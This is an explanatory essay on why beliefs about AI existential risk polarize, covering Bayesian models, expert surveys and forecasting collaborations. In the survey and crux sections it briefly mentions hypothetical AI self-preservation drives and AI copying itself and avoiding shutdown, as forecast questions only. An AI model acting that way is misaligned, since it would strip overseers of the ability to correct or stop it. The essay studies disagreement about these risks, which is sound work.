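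Even when catastrophe requires every step, a single finding can temporarily move people in opposite directions. Suppose catastrophe requires a yes to each of two questions, and a finding is certain to appear if both answers are no, has a 50 percent chance of appearing if both are yes, and never appears if they differ. A sceptic who gives "no to both" 90 percent, "yes to both" 2 percent and each mixed combination 4 percent will lower their probability of "yes to both" from 2 to 1.1 percent after seeing the finding. A worried person who starts with 10 percent on "no to both", 40 percent on "yes to both" and 25 percent on each mixed combination will raise theirs from 40 to 67 percent. But if both answers really are no, the same finding will keep appearing, and the worried person's probability will fall to 50 percent after the second appearance and 33 percent after the third, which is below where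 they started.

These results make the choice of measure important. Danenberg shows that lasting polarization is possible when a person's overall position is the sum of their beliefs on separate issues, but that there is less room for it when the position is the product of those beliefs. In the two-question example, the number of yeses the sceptic expects falls from 0.75 to 0.5, while the number the worried person expects rises from 1.25 to 1.5. A questionnaire that added up answers about AI could therefore show two people moving apart while both raised their P(doom).

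### One background belief behind several questions

Danenberg's agents learn directly that two questions are linked. Answers to different questions can also become correlated because the evidence on each depends on the same background belief. *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) models people whose many beliefs are connected in a Bayesian network. These people differ only in their priors, as in the networks of Jern and his colleagues.

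For example, suppose two steps towards catastrophe are unrelated except that safety tests supply the evidence on both. Everyone starts at 50 percent on each step, but half the population gives K 90 percent and the other half gives it 10 percent. Then one finding appears about each step, with the same likelihoods as in the patched-deception example. People who began by believing K end at 65 percent on both steps, and people who doubted it end at 39 percent on both. Estimates for the two steps would then be correlated across the population, although everyone started with the same estimates.

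Freeborn concludes that identical evidence must either make beliefs in such a population generally converge or cause the population to factionalize, which means that beliefs move apart and also become correlated with one another. If AI experts had split over shared evidence in the way he describes, their answers to different questions should have become correlated.

In a later description of the model, Freeborn and colleagues add that as people share evidence, their probabilities for whole combinations of beliefs grow closer, even while their credences in particular claims move apart. This can be true only on average, because in Danenberg's example the two people's probabilities for the combinations also moved apart. Still, it suggests that two camps could come to agree more about how the questions are connected while disagreeing more about the answers.

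It is less clear how often this happens. Freeborn's dissertation, *Polarization and Factionalization for Agents with Multiple, Related Beliefs*, argues that rational polarization arises very naturally when beliefs are related. But opposite updates were uncommon in the random trials that Jern and his colleagues ran.

### Trust that covers several topics

Even beliefs with no connection in content or evidence can become linked if people decide whom to trust by comparing opinions on all of them. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extend their earlier model, in which scientists discount results from colleagues who disagree with them, to two or three unrelated questions. The discount now depends on the overall distance between two scientists' beliefs. For two questions this is

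d = √((a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

where a₁ and a₂ are their credences on one question and b₁ and b₂ their credences on the other.

Suppose Ian and Jill are 10 percentage points apart on the question Ian is studying and 90 points apart on another. The distance between their beliefs across both questions is 0.91. With the distrust multiplier m set to 1, Jill discounts his results by 91 percent, whereas she would discount them by only 10 percent if she compared their views only on the question he is studying. With m at 1.2, she ignores his results completely. Adding the second question also lowers the value of m above which permanent camps can form, from 1 to about 0.71.

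In one set of simulations, half the scientists were certain of one answer to the first question, and the other half were certain of the opposite. Their views on the second question started out random. When the group also split on the second question, the new division followed the old one more closely than in control runs, where scientists decided whom to trust separately for each question. The same happened when both opinions developed together, and to a lesser extent with three questions. Because the questions were unrelated, which camp adopted which answer varied from run to run. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the fixed first belief could equally stand for a political party or another social identity.

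When distrust rose above m = 1, the correlation between the two beliefs fell because groups began to split into four factions, one for each combination of beliefs. Greater distrust also generally left more scientists with false beliefs.

Weatherall and O'Connor use their model to show how factions could form, but they don't claim that real factions form this way. Their result depends on the rule that a disagreement on any topic reduces trust on every topic. If scientists instead judged each other by the topic on which they agreed most, as Weatherall and O'Connor suggest they might, extra topics would give them more reasons to trust each other. Two researchers who disagreed about catastrophe but agreed about most of machine learning could then keep believing each other's results.

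### Tools and agents in a survey of experts

Field provides the most direct evidence that AI experts' answers to different questions are correlated. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 people who responded, about 10 percent, rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Participants who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The outlooks were also connected to whether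 participants wanted artificial general intelligence to be built. Those who thought humanity should develop it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought humanity should never build it.

The links may be fairly loose. Field counted two beliefs as connected if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The clusters also group statements rather than people. 77 percent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both, although the statements belong to opposite outlooks.

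The next table uses the six-step example to show why such correlations don't establish that a population has two peaks. It describes two populations in which the answers to any two steps have a correlation of exactly 0.25. In one, half the people have a 75 percent chance of answering 0.8 at each step, and the other half have a 25 percent chance. In the other, that chance varies smoothly from person to person between 0 and 100 percent, and moderate values are the most common.

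| Steps given 0.8 | Two groups | Smooth range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 18% | 15% |
| 6 | 9% | 10% |

A researcher who looked only at the correlations could not tell the first population, which has two peaks, from the second, which has one. Field's other figures do suggest that few statements divided people into extreme groups. The standard deviations were between 1.03 and 1.32, whereas an even spread over the five options would give 1.41. Smaller peaks at "agree" and "disagree" are still possible.

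Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58 percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among participants who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

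Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and the make-up of the sample could produce much of the pattern by itself. Safety researchers were only 9 percent of participants, or about ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme under which Field ran the survey. They rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. If their familiarity with a term was also two standard deviations higher than everyone else's, pooling the two groups would create a correlation of about −0.25 between familiarity and that rating, even if familiarity made no difference within either group.

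Participants also read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, which Field takes as a sign that their worldviews are robust. But a single short reading is a weak test of robustness, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

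### Which disagreements depend on others

Recorded arguments, unlike agreement ratings, can show whether people present one belief as following from another. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. The study, as revised in September 2026, covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

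Koçak and colleagues then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, even when the two speakers had never met. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs, the models listed the claims on which the arguments clashed. They marked a clash as derivative if resolving another clash would also resolve it, and as a root if it didn't depend on any other.

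Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates lie near opposite ends of the range, have three root disagreements. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large number of good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures is any guide when a failure might be final. Four more disagreements derive from the one about gradual progress, so agreeing on that would settle five of the seven.

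Across all the contradictory pairs, the models found 19,499 disagreements, of which 12,761 were roots. The rest, about 35 percent, depended on another disagreement. A typical pair had between one and two roots. The next table compares the types of root disagreement with the shares expected if people disagreed about each type of claim in proportion to how often they made it. Disagreements over definitions make up the remainder.

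| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers mostly disagreed about how AI works and what will happen, and much less than expected about facts or values. Koçak and colleagues describe the central division as one between design and emergence, or whether AI is an artefact that its makers can foresee and control or a process that develops in ways they can't. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents, although the researchers used their own judgement to match the two sides' arguments.

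The study doesn't show how strongly separate beliefs are correlated among experts. A pessimistic conclusion usually needs pessimistic premises, so pairing opposite conclusions will turn up opposed premises even if people's answers to different questions are unrelated. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that formed their views, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check didn't cover the later comparison between arguments.

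### Logical, learned or social links

Some beliefs about AI are plainly linked by logic. For example, an AI with no goals has none that would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Some of the disagreements on the podcast were derivative, meaning that they depended on another disagreement. This suggests that logical links account for a substantial part of the distance between opposing speakers, although most of their disagreements were not derivative.

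Other combinations of beliefs are harder to explain by logic. When powerful AI arrives does not determine whether it will be dangerous. Yet the safety researchers in Field's survey were more likely than academics to think that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, with averages of 3.57 and 2.40. A learned link could explain this if the same background belief, such as expecting larger systems to keep gaining unplanned abilities, made progress look both fast and hard to control. A social link could also explain it if people who trusted a group's judgement on danger accepted its view on timing too.

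One of Field's statements is that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. This has little logical connection with catastrophe, so it provides a rough test of whether trust alone ties beliefs together. If it did, agreement with the statement should correlate with the other answers as strongly as they do with each other. Field found very little correlation, which counts against a purely social explanation. However, the safety researchers gave the statement an average rating of 4.29, about a point higher than academics and people in industry did. That may reflect a shared outlook among safety researchers, though the group is too small to settle the matter.

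Weatherall and O'Connor's model gives a reason to compare research communities that have little contact with each other. If the link between expecting powerful AI soon and worrying about catastrophe is logical, it should run the same way in all of them. If trust created the link, the people most worried about catastrophe in some communities might expect powerful AI latest.

Researchers could also ask each expert how their credence on one question would change if they learned the answer to another. If experts say it wouldn't change, but their answers to the two questions are still correlated across the field, trust or having read the same things is a likelier explanation than a logical link between the questions. If they say it would change, the result is harder to interpret, because someone who adopted a set of beliefs from a group may also have learned the group's reasons for connecting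 them.

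## Whether knowledge and expertise widen disagreement

Field suggested that some AI experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety research. In that case, experts might disagree less if they all knew more. But on several other scientific topics, people who know more about science disagree more than people who know less. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and some doubt the best-known experiment on it.

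### Scientific skill and worry about climate change

For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). Participants also answered eight questions on basic science and 14 on handling numbers, which the researchers combined into one score of scientific skill. Two questionnaires measured their worldview. On average, people who favoured social hierarchy and little government interference rated the risk at 3.2, while those who favoured equality and collective action rated it at 7.4.

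This disagreement was slightly larger among skilled people, though it should have been smaller if ignorance caused it. Greater skill was associated with slightly more worry among egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The survey also covered nuclear power. The table shows the gap between people who lean strongly towards one worldview and people who lean strongly towards the other, at one standard deviation below and above average skill. Its figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

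| Risk | Change in average rating from low to high skill | Gap at low skill | Gap at high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear power | −1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

People with more skill were less worried about nuclear power, whichever worldview they held, and the gap between the worldviews was wider among them. Kahan and his colleagues call this wider gap polarization, but they surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's views had changed.

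The widening is also small. Worldview and skill together account for 30.2 percent of the variation in worry about climate change. Allowing the effect of worldview to depend on skill raises this only to 30.5 percent. Careless answers could produce a difference of this size. If one in six of the less skilled people had picked a rating at random, a true gap of 5.6 points would have been measured as 4.7. The evidence that worldview matters at every level of skill is much stronger than the evidence that it matters more among skilled people.

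### Stem cells, evolution and genetically modified food

In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked for the same pattern in the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. They used three measures of education: a person's highest qualification, whether they had taken science at both school and university, and their score on a science test. They tested whether political and religious identity made more difference to beliefs on six topics among better educated people.

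It did so at the 1 percent significance level in 16 of 24 tests on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but in none of the 12 tests on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. These last two topics had caused controversy without becoming part of America's wider political and religious conflicts.

The effects varied in size. Each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale lowered the odds that a person accepted evolution, and among people with more science education each step lowered them further, by a factor of 0.76. For stem cell research, the interactions between politics and education each accounted for only about 1 or 2 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. For climate change the figures were as high as 10 percent, but only 141 people answered all the relevant questions.

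People with higher science scores were more likely to agree with scientists about the Big Bang, evolution and nanotechnology, so better informed people were not simply more extreme. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research by Lee and colleagues, who found something similar among people who are closer to being experts. Well-informed government officials have more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens, but on some issues they follow their party more closely.

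### Reading a table about gun control

Surveys can't show whether people use their skill to defend their side, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. For some participants the study tested a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers could support either conclusion.

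The table was easy to misread. Suppose that 200 of the 300 patients who used a cream got better, compared with 90 of the 120 who didn't use it. The users improved less often, at 67 percent compared with 75 percent. But someone who compares only the 200 users who got better with the 100 who didn't, or with the 90 non-users who got better, will think the cream works. In the experiment, 59 percent of participants gave the wrong answer.

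People's politics made no meaningful difference to whether they found the right answer when the study was about skin cream, but when it was about handguns, they were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics. The researchers estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who had answered seven.

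Skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer was welcome. The more numerate conservatives were then 21 points more likely than the less numerate ones to find the right answer, and the more numerate liberals were 32 points more likely. When the right answer was unwelcome, the differences were only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Protecting an identity or checking a surprise

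Kahan and colleagues attribute the results of both studies to identity-protective reasoning, in which people handle evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark them as members of their group. An oil worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change may lose his coworkers' friendship, while his opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. He therefore has a personal interest in sharing their beliefs. A more skilled person has the same interest and is better at finding evidence for the group's view and explaining away evidence against it.

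On this account, identity-protective reasoning is "rational" in the sense that it serves a person's own interests, whereas in the Bayesian models the word means that reasoning aims at the truth. Kahan and his colleagues also expect identity-protective reasoning to be rare. Americans don't argue along party lines about whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on questions like that, skilled people should just be better informed.

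On a Bayesian explanation, knowledge can widen disagreement by giving people different background beliefs. In the patched-deception example, someone who knows nothing about safety tests might give 50 percent to K, the claim that tests miss many problems like the ones they find. For that person, the laboratory's report has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it barely affects their worry about catastrophe. The two experts give K 90 and 10 percent, so they read the report in opposite ways. But learning about tests would divide people only if they drew different conclusions about K. If they all ended up at 90 percent, they would read the report in the same way.

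This explanation doesn't easily apply to the handgun experiment, which asked what the table showed, not whether bans work. A prior belief about bans is relevant there only to someone who might have misread the table. Suppose a supporter of the ban thinks there is a 65 percent chance that any given study will favour it, but on first reading, this one doesn't seem to. She should still be 55 percent confident that the table favours the ban if she thinks such readings are right 60 percent of the time, but only 17 percent confident if she thinks they are right 90 percent of the time. Skilled people have more reason to trust their reading, so their prior beliefs should affect their answers less.

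Bayesians can do better by supposing that people check surprising results more carefully. Imagine that everyone's first impression of the table is wrong, and that people look again 80 percent of the time if it surprises them and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. A second look reveals the right answer to 75 percent of skilled people and 40 percent of the others. The people who are surprised are those whose side the right answer supports, so their advantage is

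Skilled people: (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.75 = 45 percentage points

Others: (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 24 percentage points

These inputs were chosen to resemble the experiment's results, but the advantage would grow with skill whatever the inputs, as long as people look again more often when surprised. It would grow in the same way if people looked again because the first impression threatened their identity, so the experiment can't show whether surprise or a threat to identity made them look again.

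One unexpected result suggests that participants' expectations affected their answers. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective.

In the climate survey, only 3 percent of participants solved a mammogram problem that required applying Bayes' rule explicitly, but the Bayesian explanation requires only that skilled people weigh evidence roughly as the rule would. Drummond and Fischhoff also raise a simpler possibility, that education increases people's confidence faster than their knowledge. This would explain why other studies found wider gaps even among people who merely thought they knew a lot about science. Better educated people may also be more aware of what their party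 or church expects them to say.

### Replications and direct measures of belief

Several researchers have failed to reproduce the motivated numeracy effect, in which political bias increases with numerical skill. Ballarini and Sloman reported one failure in a study of how to reduce bias. Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), published a guest post questioning whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication.

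Later attempts are harder to dismiss. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) reports that *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not find the effect. Some of the same researchers had worked on both papers. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) found no such link in a large probability sample of Americans.

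The original estimate was imprecise. The advantage grew by 20 points between low and high numeracy, with a margin of error of 16. Even if the true figure were 20, a study of the same size and design would find a significant effect only about 70 percent of the time, and if it were 10, less than a quarter of the time. A single failed replication would therefore be weak evidence against the effect, but repeated failures, including one in a large sample, make it doubtful that the effect is large or reliable.

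These failures don't favour the Bayesian explanation, because it also implies that extra checking of surprising results should have produced the effect. They also leave open whether people at every level of skill favour their own side. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure people's prior beliefs as well as their group membership, since beliefs and membership usually go together. Strömbäck and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Tappin found that more analytic people came closer to a Bayesian benchmark when updating their beliefs. This suggests that skilled people use their prior beliefs more consistently. But those priors may still have come from group loyalty, in which case careful updating would preserve some of its influence.

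*Contested science* measured people's beliefs before and after they read evidence. Only 11.9 percent of participants moved to a more extreme version of their original view on climate change, and 8.8 percent on nanotechnology. People with better insight into their own interpretation of evidence were less likely to become more extreme. Knowing when one has misread something may therefore protect against extreme views better than knowing more facts.

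### Which kind of AI expertise

Worry about AI may rise with knowledge of the safety literature and fall with knowledge of machine learning. In Field's survey, the most concerned participants knew the safety concepts best but were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than other participants. A survey that combined both kinds of knowledge into one score of AI expertise could find no relation to worry, because the opposite relations would cancel out.

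Field found that people who were more familiar with the safety concepts worried more on average. In the climate survey, by contrast, skill had little relation to average worry but went with a slightly wider gap. Field doesn't report how widely opinions varied at each level of familiarity, so his results can't show whether knowledge of AI safety also widens disagreement. Even the difference in averages may depend on how researchers measure knowledge, since the AI Impacts median was no lower among people who had given the subject little thought.

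In the 2022 forecasting tournament, groups with more specialised knowledge agreed more closely on a logarithmic scale, with estimates varying most among superforecasters and least among specialists in existential risk. On a percentage scale, however, the AI experts were more divided than the superforecasters. The closer agreement on the logarithmic scale may have causes other than knowledge. The superforecasters were the largest group, which makes extreme answers more likely, and the specialists had chosen to work on the subject.

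People's choice of work could create differences between fields even if knowledge had no effect on anyone's views. Suppose 20 of 100 machine-learning researchers are worried about catastrophe, and 10 of these leave to work on AI safety. The share of worried people in machine learning falls from 20 to 11 percent, and the safety field gains 10 worried experts who know a lot about machine learning. A survey would then show more disagreement between the two fields, although nobody has changed their mind.

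An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning machine-learning researchers to a course on AI safety or on something else, and recording their estimates of the probability of catastrophe before and after. If knowledge of the safety literature generally raises worry, most estimates in the first group should rise compared with the second. If it divides people, low initial estimates should fall and high ones should rise. A similar trial could assign safety researchers to a course on machine learning, which would show whether technical knowledge makes people less worried or whether less worried people are more likely to acquire it.

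## What happened when the camps shared evidence

A few studies have recorded the same people's views about AI before and after they heard arguments about its risks or watched it improve for several months. Two groups' estimates might converge, polarize, stay about the same, or rise or fall in parallel.

### Persuasion in the 2022 tournament

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for thoughtful forecasts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that beliefs hardly converged, and that on AI neither the experts nor the superforecasters persuaded the other group much. The median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, compared with 2.13 percent for the median superforecaster.

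Some readers thought the participants had not really engaged with each other. Participants had many other questions to answer, discussion within teams had tailed off, and one participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Most of these objections appeared in July 2023, but the Forecasting Research Institute had already run a smaller, more intensive project in April and May that helps to test them. The full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

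### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put AI extinction risk below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected each to give a figure above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

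Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant in which the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

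| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8 percent in log-odds. Both means fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them.

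Little of this movement came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a point of argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The camps converged slightly, but the main result was that they still disagreed.

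Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' lists of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own, and both groups mentioned how hard it would be to kill everyone. The sceptics summarised the case for concern about equally well. The comparison was informal, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

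Adversarial collaborations in other fields often end without a clear change of mind. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### What it would be worth to know the answer

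Since the two groups could not persuade each other, they looked for events by 2030 that might change their minds. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each crux, a participant gave the chance c that the event would happen and their credence p₁ in catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out p₀, the credence if it didn't, from the participant's current credence p:

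p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

This equation is the Reflection principle. The method assumes that nobody expects their own view to drift on average, so it could not have detected the predictable polarization that Dorst describes.

The value of a crux to one person is the amount of uncertainty they expect it to remove. The published figures match the usual measure of uncertainty, entropy, with logarithms in base 10:

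H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value = H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone starts with a 20 percent credence in catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her credence will rise to 28 percent if it does and fall to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. Her entropy, a measure of her uncertainty, is 0.217 now, and she expects the answer to lower it to 0.213, or by about 2 percent. A reduction of that size was enough to place a question among the better cruxes for the concerned group.

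A separate measure concerns pairs of people. It adds up how much each would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view if the other were right. For credences a and b, this total is

disagreement = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows how the answer would affect the pair whose response was typical, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael. It gives disagreement in natural logarithms.

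| | Blake's credence in catastrophe | Yael's credence | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gives the event a 15 percent chance and Yael gives it 31.5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a 22 percent chance by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Expected disagreement is then 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92, or about 1.07, which is 5.35 percent lower than now, using unrounded figures. They express this as a fall of about 1.2 percentage points in the gap. Averaging the gaps directly gives a slightly smaller fall of about 1 point.

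Even this small convergence depends on whose probability of the event one uses. Blake, the sceptic, expects the tests to find nothing and Yael, the concerned participant, to become less worried, so by his figures the gap should fall to 20.9 points. By Yael's figures, it should stay at 22.7, because under Reflection she can't expect her own credence to fall, and she knows Blake's will hardly change.

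### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

Resolving a single crux could in principle remove almost all of a large disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 and 40 percent, but agree that catastrophe is about 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which they put at 1 and 44 percent, so they will nearly agree about the risk once they learn whether the growth has happened.

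Blake and Yael, by contrast, disagree much more about how dangerous AI would be after the event than about how likely the event is. If testers found the abilities, both would become more worried, but Yael would still consider catastrophe more than 100 times as likely as Blake would. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which testers find nothing and the concerned become slightly less worried.

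Reflection also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone whose credence is 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance to reaching 1 percent or higher, because a greater chance would raise their expected credence above 0.1 percent. The median sceptic would rise to 1 percent if testers found the abilities, but gave only a 1 percent chance that they would find them. Early events may also settle little, since 70 years remain between 2030 and 2100.

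The figure of 5 percent describes a typical pair and a single question. The same crux would remove 23 percent of the disagreement between two other participants, Flint and Riley, and would increase disagreement for some pairs. The researchers didn't ask what people would think if several surprising events happened together, so the cruxes might explain more of the disagreement in combination. Participants made most of their forecasts in about ten minutes, and some answers changed a lot when they spent an hour on the same question.

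One question revealed possible polarization. Participants estimated how their credence would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that more dangerous systems would follow. But the concerned split six to five, with the majority becoming less worried, and the sceptics were divided too. The growth would move many individuals in opposite directions, but it would not drive the camps apart as the patched-deception report could.

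### Different cruxes and different people to trust

For six of the questions, the next table shows the share of uncertainty that the median member of each group expected to lose by learning the answer. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| By 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
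| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

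Sceptics were most interested in lethal technology and in real cases of AI seeking power, while the concerned were more interested in progress on alignment. If theorists solved alignment in principle, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would drop from 25 to 2 percent, but the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1 percent. Research that answered one camp's questions might therefore do nothing to persuade the other. The median member of each group would not change their estimate in response to some popular topics, such as American economic growth averaging 4 percent or the government requiring testing before release.

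Of the questions about events before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If the superforecasters' median estimate reached 5 percent, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1 percent. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their view was not clearly a reason to follow.

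Riley and a sceptic called Claire show how this question could increase disagreement. Riley's estimate would fall from 30 percent to 15 percent if the researchers halved theirs, and rise to 33.8 percent if they didn't. Claire's would stay at one in a billion either way. Since both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, the researchers calculated that the answer would increase Riley and Claire's disagreement by about 10 percent on average. This would not be polarization, because only Riley's estimate would move.

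The results suggest that the camps trust different people, but the two questions don't compare them fairly. The superforecasters' median would have to rise more than tenfold, whereas the alignment researchers would only have to halve their estimates. A sceptic who thinks those researchers are far too worried has little reason to react when they become somewhat less worried. It would be better to ask each camp how it would respond if the other side's experts changed their estimates by the same amount in log-odds, in either direction.

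People might follow their peers because they want to fit in or because they expect their peers to have learned something important. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the second reason is more likely, but the project could not distinguish between the two.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the median probability that AI would cause at least one of them. The medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period.

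| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics spread the danger over centuries, while the concerned put nearly all of it before 2100. But much of the groups' agreement about the next thousand years comes from counting other bad outcomes besides existential catastrophe. Their final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 5.3 apart in natural log-odds. Counting the other outcomes by the same date reduces the gap to 1.9, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 0.4. In percentage points, counting the other outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrows it to 10.

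This is partial agreement on a different question, and it didn't require anyone to change their mind. It does show that the sceptics were not generally relaxed about AI. They gave a 4 percent chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2 percent. But they gave only a 0.02 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, compared with the concerned group's 12 percent.

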